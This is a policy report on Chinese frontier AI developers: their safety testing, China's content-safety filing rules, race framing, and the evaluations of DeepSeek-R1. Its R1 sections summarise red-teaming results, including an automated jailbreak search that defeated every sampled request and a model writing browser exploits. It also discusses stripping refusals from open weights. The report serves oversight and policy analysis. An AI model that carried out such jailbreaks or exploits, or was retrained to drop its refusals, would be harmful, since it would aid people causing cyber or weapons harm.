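# Safety practices at Chinese frontier AI developers and the idea of a national AI race

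## Chinese AI developers, safety testing and the idea of a race

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest ones, and since late 2024 a group of Chinese companies has trailed them by months. These models can write software and carry out long tasks on their own, and the same skills could help someone break into a computer network or produce a weapon. Developers can test for such abilities before releasing a model. Chinese developers differ considerably in what they have tested for and how much of that testing they have made public. One explanation for the gaps in testing and disclosure is that these companies are in a race between China and the United States and feel they cannot slow down.

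### The developers

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. The most prominent companies in the field include four start-ups (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) and three large internet groups with their own AI teams (Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent).

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer, which also funded it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not let in outside investors until June 2026. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the company then raised about 50 billion yuan, some 20 billion of it Liang's own money. According to one of Jiang's sources, Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making models more intelligent. A second, larger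 round followed in the autumn. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* names among the backers Tencent and the battery maker CATL, which had both invested in the first round, and the telecoms groups China Mobile and China Telecom. Their joint vehicle holds 17.3 per cent of a company now worth about 615 billion yuan ($92 billion). Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions also took part, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Their money came after DeepSeek's early success, which Meinhardt and colleagues concluded the company had achieved with little or no direct state support.

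Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. It grew out of Tsinghua University, and its early investors included Alibaba, Tencent and state entities. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, in 2023, and Alibaba and Tencent have also invested in it. Moonshot has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong share listing and hopes to raise $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). It has also been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting Kimi and sharing the revenue. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, expected the listing in the first quarter of 2027. MiniMax, based in Shanghai, already trades in Hong Kong. In December 2026 it launched M4, its largest model so far, under the heading "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints",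 a reference to Chinese developers' shortage of computing power.

Alibaba, whose cloud-computing arm develops the Qwen models, is the large group that matters most for what follows. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has released less of its work openly. It offered Doubao-Seed-2.0, its main model of early 2026, through its own app and a paid cloud service, according to TechNode's *ByteDance releases Doubao Seed 2.0* (2026). The app had passed 100 million daily users by December 2025, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. ByteDance's open releases were more specialised and included a model for operating screen interfaces and another for writing code. Tencent also builds models, some of them open, but it may have more influence as an investor in DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot.

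DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot have all released leading models with open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output, and anyone can download, run and modify them if they are open. The training data usually stays private. In August 2026, Alibaba and MiniMax both announced new models and said they planned to publish the weights, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, found that most Chinese labs publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their paid products.

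Some developers give away their main product, their models, to attract users, and hope that some of those users will buy something else. Meinhardt and colleagues were unsure how well this would pay. Alibaba can sell these users cloud computing. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own, so they work with other providers or install models on customers' machines. By March 2025, at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had built DeepSeek models into their systems. A company with this plan has a commercial reason to release models early and often, whatever it thinks about the United States.

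### Testing, documentation and safety frameworks

A developer worried about severe harm can take three separate measures. It can run pre-release safety evaluations, which test for harmful abilities or behaviour before the public can use the model. It can publish a model card or system card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities, limits and test results. Chinese developers often publish a technical report instead, written mainly for other engineers. A developer can also adopt a safety framework, a written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold.

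A developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities, publish a technical report or adopt a safety policy without doing the other two. For example, the developer of an invented model, Cormorant, might spend three weeks testing whether it can help plan an attack on a power grid, decide that it can't, and release it without mentioning the tests. The public could not tell that company from one that had tested nothing. Or the developer might publish a careful forty-page report on Cormorant's design and its scores in mathematics and coding, but leave out misuse because nobody looked into it. Or it might have a policy on its website promising to hold back any model that passes a certain level of hacking skill, but never measure Cormorant's hacking skill, so the policy would never be applied.

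If a university group downloads Cormorant and gets it to write a working computer virus, the group learns something about the model but almost nothing about whether the company ran the same test, since the company may have seen the same result and released Cormorant anyway. There are therefore three separate questions about any model: what the developer tested, what it published, and what outsiders found afterwards. Only the second is easy to answer. A published result is fair evidence that the developer ran a test, but the absence of one is weak evidence that it did not.

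Safety tests in a developer's technical report may have been run before or after the model's release, and readers can't tell which unless the developer gives a date. Alibaba published its report on Qwen3 two weeks after the model's launch in 2025, and Moonshot published its report on Kimi K2 two and a half weeks after launch, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Results may also depend on who runs the tests. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that many leading models perform differently in independent tests than in their developers' own figures, to varying degrees.

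### Two kinds of safety test

"Safety testing" covers at least two very different activities. A content-safety test checks whether a model avoids producing prohibited text, which in China includes some political content. For example, a tester might ask for a speech that insults the country's leaders, and the model passes if it declines or changes the subject. Chinese rules for public chatbots focus mostly on tests like this one.

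A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model *could* help cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The tester might give the model the code of a widely used mail program and ask it to find a flaw and write a working attack. If the model refuses, the tester can't tell whether it could have done the task. The result is an estimate of how far the model got and how much it would help someone with bad intentions.

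A company can therefore ask a model many thousands of content questions and still not know whether the model can break into a server. Some tests are easy to misread because they ask about weapons but measure only refusals. Counting how often a model refuses to give a nerve agent recipe, for example, doesn't show whether the recipe would have worked.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examined several Chinese research institutes with government ties. It found tests for output that China considers harmful to its national image, and tests of whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of this work was sometimes unclear. It covered institutes, not the companies that decide when to release a model.

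### Why open weights raise the stakes

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can correct mistakes after launch. It can add service-level safeguards (filters that check requests and answers), block an abusive customer or, in the worst case, switch the model off. None of this works on a copy that somebody has already downloaded, because the filters run on the developer's servers and the developer can't recall the copy.

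Refusal training is also fragile in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Users of a closed model need a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, and the company can try to block each one it discovers. The licences for open-weight models mostly give general permission to modify them. For example, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 were both released under the MIT License, which allows anyone to alter a model and pass it on. Good results on a content-safety test therefore provide limited reassurance about an open-weight model, and its underlying ability matters more.

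Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot presented its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights on 4 November. Moonshot could still have withheld the weights during those twelve days, but after releasing them it could no longer control any risks it had failed to test for.

Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. An attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix can then attack users who don't yet have the update. *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by the independent research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 study in which Z.ai's GLM 5.3 did this for the web browser Firefox. The model produced working attacks against six releases, and each attack needed a single click from the victim.

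Open weights have one safety advantage, which is that outsiders can examine the model as closely as they like without the developer's permission. This is a large part of why so much outside evidence about Chinese models exists. But outsiders gather this evidence after release, too late to change the decision to publish the weights.

### Race framing and the capability gap

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between nations in which falling behind is the main danger. It became common after DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. R1's ability and low cost shocked investors, and the American chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, soon met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. Singer and colleagues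 saw an "unmistakable urgency" to speed up AI development among Chinese leaders in the months after R1's release.

People on both sides still use this framing. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". The *South China Morning Post* ran the article in a section called "Tech War". The Chinese government presents open models as an answer to American export controls, which have limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

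This framing raises the suspicion that companies seen as carrying a nation's hopes drop safety tests that would slow them down, or never start them. The suspicion is plausible, because a serious dangerous-capability evaluation takes specialists, computing power and time, and a bad result may delay a launch. But a sparse testing record would not confirm it by itself. A company may skip such tests because no law requires them, because it lacks the staff, or because it fears a domestic rival. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai compete for the same users, and rushing to beat each other would look much the same from outside as rushing to win a national race.

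How much a delay would matter depends on how close the contest is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the gap between the best Chinese open-weight model and the best American models at about three months. The gap is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, so the gap has shrunk by this measure.

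Raschka counted only public models, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The comparison also excludes closed Chinese models such as ByteDance's. Other measures show a wider gap. Using its own index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. It also found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1, which is hard to reconcile with Raschka's trend. The secret tests deserve some extra weight, since a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. If Raschka is right, four weeks of safety testing would equal nearly a third of a Chinese developer's lag behind the leader,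 but it would be closer to a tenth of the lag measured on the secret tests.

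## What Chinese rules require before a model is released

A company must assess a chatbot's safety and file it with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. This requirement comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other departments. The assessment tests content safety against detailed pass marks, but does not evaluate dangerous capabilities.

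### Which companies have to file

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which means roughly that it could sway public opinion or get large numbers of people to act together. The Measures do not define the phrase, but a general chatbot that discusses news and politics is an obvious candidate. The rules also cover companies that offer a model only through a programming interface (API), because Article 22 counts that as a service. Article 17 sets no deadline of its own and refers to other state rules for the details.

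Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size without filing it, and a bank can use one to sort its own paperwork. The regulator made this exemption explicit after public comment on its April 2023 draft, according to *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun by 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023). They thought it would greatly reduce developers' legal burden while a model is in development.

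### From self-assessment to filing

Companies base the assessment on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. The document's successor, in force since 1 November 2025, is a formal national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Some of the companies that have to pass the assessment helped write the requirements. Alibaba's cloud arm worked on both documents, Z.ai on the 2024 one, and DeepSeek and MiniMax on the 2025 standard.

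A company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. Under the 2024 document, it records whether it meets each requirement, with evidence. If it does the work in-house, its legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person responsible for legal compliance all sign the report. A company that falls short on some points can still submit the report, as long as it explains why. It then gives "partially met" as its overall conclusion. The document does not specify how officials should treat such a filing.

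The rules give little detail on the regulator's own checks. The Interim Measures do not describe officials questioning a model before accepting a filing, but they would allow it. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms during inspections and to give inspectors technical support. An appendix to the 2025 standard reads like instructions for an outside examiner, who opens the service, enters test questions, checks records and interviews the staff who monitor it. Neither text sets a separate pass mark for questions that officials choose.

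Providers file with local offices of the CAC. In January and February 2026, 48 new services completed filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Another 46 applications or functions completed registration, a separate procedure. These announcements show the public which services have completed the process, but the Measures don't require companies to publish their assessment reports or scores. Officials may warn a company that breaks the rules or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

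Developers often replace the model behind a chatbot several times a year. Both TC260's document and the 2025 standard require companies to have a procedure for repeating the safety assessment in-house after an important update. Each company decides which updates are important.

### Risk categories and pass marks

Both documents list 31 risks in five groups. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them.

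| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, spreading false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
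| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, endangering someone's health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, useless answers | 20 |

The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, so the company has some choice over the rest of the bank. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and people check the model's answers. It also runs automated checks on at least 1,000 questions, using lists of banned keywords and AI classifiers. The 2024 document required separate samples for the keyword and classifier checks. In every check, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

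A model that refused every question would do very well on this part, so there is a separate test of refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer have to cover China's political system, history, culture and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a model can't pass by avoiding China as a topic. The company tests the model on at least 300 questions of each kind. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

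Human checkers also review a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the training data, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. If more than 5 per cent of the content from a source is illegal or "unhealthy", the company must not train on that source.

TC260's 2024 document required the pass and refusal rates but only recommended the sizes of the question banks. The 2025 standard keeps the 90 per cent figure as a requirement but puts the bank sizes and refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference". The appendix also broadens the questions, which now have to cover every language and medium that the service supports.

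### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to launch an invented model, Cormorant, as a chatbot and uses the figures in the 2025 standard. Human checkers find fault with 64 of its answers to 1,000 questions, so it scores 93.6 per cent. The automated check flags 91 of another 1,000 answers, so it scores 90.9 per cent. Cormorant passes both checks. It also passes the refusal test by refusing 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 97 per cent.

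However, Cormorant refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, including several harmless ones about the Tang dynasty. The limit is 15. A model has to meet every threshold, so Cormorant fails the whole part of the assessment that deals with its output.

The developer retrains Cormorant to be less cautious. It now refuses only 12 of the harmless questions, but only 282 of the forbidden ones, three short of the 285 it needs. After another round of training, it refuses 288 forbidden questions and 14 harmless ones, and passes. Training that helps a model meet one limit can make it miss the other, so meeting both may take substantial work.

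The 90 per cent pass mark applies to all the risks together, so a model can pass despite a serious weakness in one of them. If the bank has 2,000 questions and 50 of them are about terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 terrorism questions. Cormorant could give an unacceptable answer to every one and lose only 2.5 percentage points. The developer can also write the questions and grade the answers itself, so a company that wanted an easy test could probably set one.

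### What the test leaves out

A few of the 31 risks involve severe harm. Instructions for building a bomb would presumably count as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health. But a model passes such a question by refusing to answer, so these questions don't evaluate dangerous capabilities.

In 2024 TC260 also told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no questions or pass marks for these risks, a lack of concrete tests that Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, pointed out in a 2024 talk. Ng says in *AI Policy in China* that if regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could ask developers to add a test for them to the existing self-assessment.

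The 2025 standard does not adopt that idea, and it drops the passage on long-term risks. It requires companies to check models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and to watch for attacks through users' input. These measures protect a model from attackers, but the standard does not require companies to test how much the model could help an attacker. It also requires no test for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down an AI system.

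The rules apply less clearly to open-weight models. The Interim Measures regulate services and do not mention weights or downloads. A company that only posts the weights, and runs no chatbot or API for the Chinese public, seems to fall under the exemption in Article 2, though the text leaves some doubt. A company that also runs a public service for the same model must file that service, but the Measures do not require it to finish the filing before it posts the weights.

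If a company does run the test, some of the result also applies to downloaded copies of the model. Both documents define the tested output as what the model produces before any further processing, so a filter on the company's servers can't improve the score. Weights that pass are therefore fairly good at avoiding prohibited content on their own, at least until somebody retrains them to stop refusing.

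The 2024 document also required anyone who built a public service on another company's model to use one already filed with the regulator. This gave developers who wanted Chinese businesses to build on their open-weight models an indirect reason to file them. The 2025 standard does not repeat this rule, although Article 7 of the Measures still requires providers to use models from "lawful sources".

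### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

TC260 now discusses extreme risks in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. It released the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later, jointly with China's national computer emergency response centre. The CAC guided the work, and Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. The framework is not binding. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compared it to the voluntary AI risk guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

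Sheehan and Singer consider Version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese government discussion of the risks of open weights. One concern is that a flaw in an open model will spread to all the products that other companies build on it. Another is that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it is only a call for stronger assessment of how flaws spread. Such assessment would do little to stop a criminal from retraining a model that has no flaws in the ordinary sense.

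The framework also warns that terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends that developers keep sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data. This approach suits open-weight models better than a filter on prompts or outputs does, because the protection would be in the weights. Developers would still need a dangerous-capability evaluation to find out whether the approach had worked.

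To address loss of control, the framework recommends that humans keep the final say at critical stages. It also proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, though these would not work on downloaded copies of a model.

Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn parts of the framework into standards faster than the United States would. Four months after the first version came out, TC260 had drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. But Sheehan and Singer also thought the main purpose of China's binding rules would still be to control political content. The 2025 standard, which took effect about six weeks after the framework's second version came out, fits this second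 expectation.

### Frontier rules and the planned AI law

For now, China does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, according to Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. The system relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to a summary of an interview with Zhang in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The summary is brief and second-hand, but Zhang was one of the main drafters of the 2024 document and the 2025 standard. The account also agrees with those texts, which require companies to keep monitoring content but set no recurring test for dangerous capabilities. CAICT, a government research institute, invites companies to enter their models for safety tests, but participation is voluntary.

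The interview also covered how experts shaped amendments to the Interim Measures. These may be the changes between the April 2023 draft and the final text, which made the exemption for research explicit. The CAC was still handling filings under the Measures in March 2026.

Regulators have also written rules for particular kinds of AI service. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), traces these rules from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to chatbots with human-like personalities in 2026. In July 2026 the CAC reopened public comment on a draft revision of its general rules for internet services. The draft has a new section on services that use AI, which includes stronger measures against "larger" AI safety risks, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). Depending on the final wording, that section could give regulators a basis for requiring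 tests of dangerous capabilities. But the draft, too, is about online services, so it might do little about weights that people download and run themselves.

A general AI law could go further, but China still doesn't have one. Ng noted that the government announced plans for such a law in June 2023, and that a senior legislative official later seemed to prefer flexible use of existing rules. At the annual legislative session in 2026, the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster work on AI legislation. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported that in July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planning agency, also promised to speed up the law.

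On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the commission, said it would accelerate "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Such standards could apply to a model during development, a stage that the Interim Measures exempt. But Wang's remarks, as Caixin reported them, included no timetable or specific tests.

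Open-weight models might escape a new law as well. Two groups of Chinese scholars, one led by Zhang, had drafted their own versions by 2024. According to Ng, both drafts included special requirements for AI systems above a certain size and exemptions for open-source AI. If the government adopted similar exemptions, they could cover many of the most capable models that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot release.

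## DeepSeek-R1: what was tested before and after release

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with a technical paper that described some safety training but gave no results from safety tests. Within weeks, outside researchers found that attacks could easily get the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. DeepSeek published its own safety evaluation in *Nature* about eight months after the release, and the results for the model without added safeguards were nearly as bad as those the outside researchers had found. What DeepSeek tested before the release is still mostly unknown.

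### What DeepSeek published at launch

The launch paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is mainly about teaching a model to reason through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. DeepSeek trained an existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, in four stages, the last of which rewarded responses for being helpful and harmless as well as correct. DeepSeek judged helpfulness by the final answer alone, but judged harmlessness by the whole response, including the reasoning that R1 writes out first. This makes sense because users can read the reasoning, and a dangerous instruction is as dangerous there as in the final answer.

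DeepSeek reported that this training lowered R1's score on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. R1 answered 63.7 per cent of the questions correctly, against 68.0 per cent for V3, a DeepSeek model built on the same base. DeepSeek said that R1 refused some of the questions after "safety RL", and that it could have scored over 70 per cent without this training. So the company had some idea at launch of how safety training had changed R1's behaviour, but the paper has no figure for how much safer R1 had become.

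The main results table in the DeepSeek-R1 paper covers 20 benchmarks, all of which test abilities such as general knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions. R1 did better than 96.3 per cent of human competitors on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and answered 71.5 per cent of a set of very hard biology, physics and chemistry questions correctly. Scores like these are a reason to check whether a model can also write attack code or help with a chemical weapon. The paper reports no such check and has no section on safety or misuse.

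R1's model card was a guide for engineers that pointed readers to DeepSeek's chatbot and API, explained how to run the models locally and recommended settings. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no information on intended uses, biases, risks or limitations in DeepSeek's model card. However, the index's entry links to the card for V3-Base, so this is only indirect evidence about R1's.

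DeepSeek released eight models that day, and R1 was the only one that had gone through the harmlessness stage. R1-Zero, an experimental version, learned only from rewards for correct answers in the right format. DeepSeek made the other six by distillation, training smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1's help. It used no reinforcement learning on these six. They may have learned from the samples to refuse some requests, but DeepSeek published no figures on this either.

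### The Cisco test

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the release, researchers from the network equipment maker Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. They then used a program to search for a jailbreak for each request. They counted an attack as successful if R1 complied, which they checked with software and by hand. The test cost less than $50.

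All 50 attacks on R1 succeeded. According to SecurityWeek, the success rate was 26 per cent (13 of 50) for OpenAI's o1 and between 36 and 96 per cent for the other models. R1 therefore did far worse than o1, but the next-worst model failed on 48 requests, and a difference of two could easily be chance. R1's result is also compatible with a true success rate below 100 per cent. If the true rate were 94 per cent, a random sample of 50 would still produce 50 successes about one time in twenty.

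Fortune (2025) described the result as a problem with the safeguards of DeepSeek's chatbot. But Cisco did not specify whether its team had used DeepSeek's own service or a copy of the weights running elsewhere. DeepSeek's later figures showed that this choice makes a large difference to the results.

Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test can't show this, because it compared finished models that differ in many ways. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put less work into refusals than OpenAI did. Cisco also sells protection for AI systems and used the write-up to recommend that businesses buy third-party guardrails. Neither this commercial interest nor the unsupported suggestion about training makes Cisco's count wrong.

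Other early tests in English had similar results. The *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), from Enkrypt AI, another security company, rated R1 as highly vulnerable to producing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. It found R1 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output, four times more toxic than OpenAI's GPT-4o and three times more biased than Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Each of these figures compares R1 with a different model, so they can't be used to rank the models overall. They also don't show whether the weapons content would have helped anyone build a weapon.

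An academic study, *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), found that open reasoning models, including R1, were much less safe than OpenAI's o3-mini, both on ordinary safety questions and under attack. R1's written reasoning raised more safety concerns than its final answers, even though DeepSeek had included the reasoning in its harmlessness training. The study also found that models with stronger reasoning could do more harm when they answered an unsafe question, which makes refusals more important as models improve.

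### Anthropic's claim about biological weapons

In February 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on the podcast *ChinaTalk* that a DeepSeek model had generated information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said it had done worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested. He said he did not think DeepSeek's current models were dangerous in this way, though later ones might be.

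Amodei leads a direct competitor of DeepSeek, and he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China at the time. In the interview he did not name the model or give technical details of the test, so outsiders could not check the result. His account can't support much on its own, but a test for hard-to-find information comes closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation than Cisco's count of refusals does.

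### A test based on the Chinese standard

A team at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, tested R1 in Chinese (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*). Its benchmark was based on TC260's 2024 document, which Chinese companies were then using for their mandatory self-assessments. The team compared R1 and V3 with ten models from the Chinese Qwen, Baichuan, ChatGLM and Yi families. Most of the ten were much smaller than R1, and the Qwen models were from an older generation.

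In one part of the test, the models had to identify risky content in multiple-choice questions (1,567 of them, calculated from the published percentages). R1 got 71.41 per cent right, V3 84.17 per cent and the best model, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, 91.13 per cent. R1 was weakest on discrimination, at 50.22 per cent, and on content that violates core socialist values, at 64.91 per cent. It may have lost some points by being cautious. In one published example, about a disputed reef in the South China Sea, R1 gave a safe reply but did not choose any of the options.

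In the other part, the models were supposed to refuse risky questions. R1 refused 67.60 per cent, which works out to 313 of 463 questions. V3 refused 59.83 per cent and the best model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, 77.71 per cent. R1's refusal rate varied widely by subject. It refused 93.98 per cent of the questions about core socialist values, more than any other model, but only 31.98 per cent of those about discrimination. This fits the refusals DeepSeek had noticed on Chinese SimpleQA. It suggests that DeepSeek had worked on politically sensitive questions before the launch and cared less about discrimination.

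Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the models gave harmful answers, and R1's rate was zero. Cisco had published a figure of 100 per cent for the same model only weeks earlier. The two results are compatible because Cisco's program kept looking for a jailbreak until it found one, while the Chinese team didn't report using any. Their questions also covered different subjects. The Chinese team seems to have had a narrow idea of harm, since one of its own examples shows R1 suggesting ways to discriminate by age.

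It's hard to tell from this evidence whether R1 would have passed the official assessment. Its refusal rate was well below the 95 per cent that the 2024 document requires for forbidden questions. But a company writes its own questions for the assessment, and it might have chosen ones that R1 refused more often. A harm rate of zero would meet the separate requirement that 90 per cent of answers be acceptable.

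### DeepSeek's evaluation in *Nature*

On 17 September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account of R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which included a statement on ethics and safety. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rated R1's own safety as "moderate", comparable with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and wrote that DeepSeek's "risk control system" raised it to a "superior" level. The detailed results are in a supplement to the article and in a later version of *DeepSeek-R1*.

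The risk control system is part of DeepSeek's service and is not included when someone downloads R1. It compares each user's question with a list of keywords and flags conversations that match. DeepSeek-V3 then checks the flagged conversations against 11 rules, and the system withdraws the response if it breaks them. Among other things, the rules prohibit discrimination, hacking advice and instructions for making weapons, and they require responses to comply with "local policies". DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the system, so its figures allow a fairly direct comparison between its service and the released weights.

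DeepSeek first reported scores on six public safety benchmarks. They cover self-harm, fraud, bias, violence and other harmful subjects, and one also checks whether a model refuses harmless questions. DeepSeek compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1, GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. With the risk control system, R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 94.6 and Qwen2.5 at 95.3. Without the system, R1's average fell to 85.9, the lowest of the group.

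That fall comes entirely from HarmBench, the only benchmark for which DeepSeek gave separate scores with and without the system. R1 scored 89.3 with the system and 35.0 without it. DeepSeek blamed the low score on R1's failure to refuse questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". But copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench's 400 text requests, so if DeepSeek used the full set, they account for at most 25 of the 65 points that R1 lost without the system. When DeepSeek left R1's written reasoning out of the evaluation, the score without the system rose from 35.0 to 58.0. This supports the finding in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* that the reasoning was less safe than the answers.

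DeepSeek also wrote its own test, covering 28 subjects in four groups: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethical issues. It wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each subject and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. A later version of GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek checked a sample of the grades against human judgement and found that the two agreed more than 95 per cent of the time.

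Without the risk control system, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of these questions, the highest rate of any model in the comparison, followed by GPT-4o at 22.0 per cent. With the system, R1's unsafe rate fell to 8.5 per cent, but its refusal rate rose from 5.6 to 27.3 per cent. DeepSeek counted the increase in refusals as a disadvantage because it preferred a safe answer with a warning to a refusal.

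In its commentary, DeepSeek describes R1 more favourably than these numbers justify, writing that it "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour. That is reasonable for R1 with the risk control system, since only 6.6 per cent of its answers on the subject were unsafe. Without the system, 28.9 per cent were unsafe, again the worst result in the comparison.

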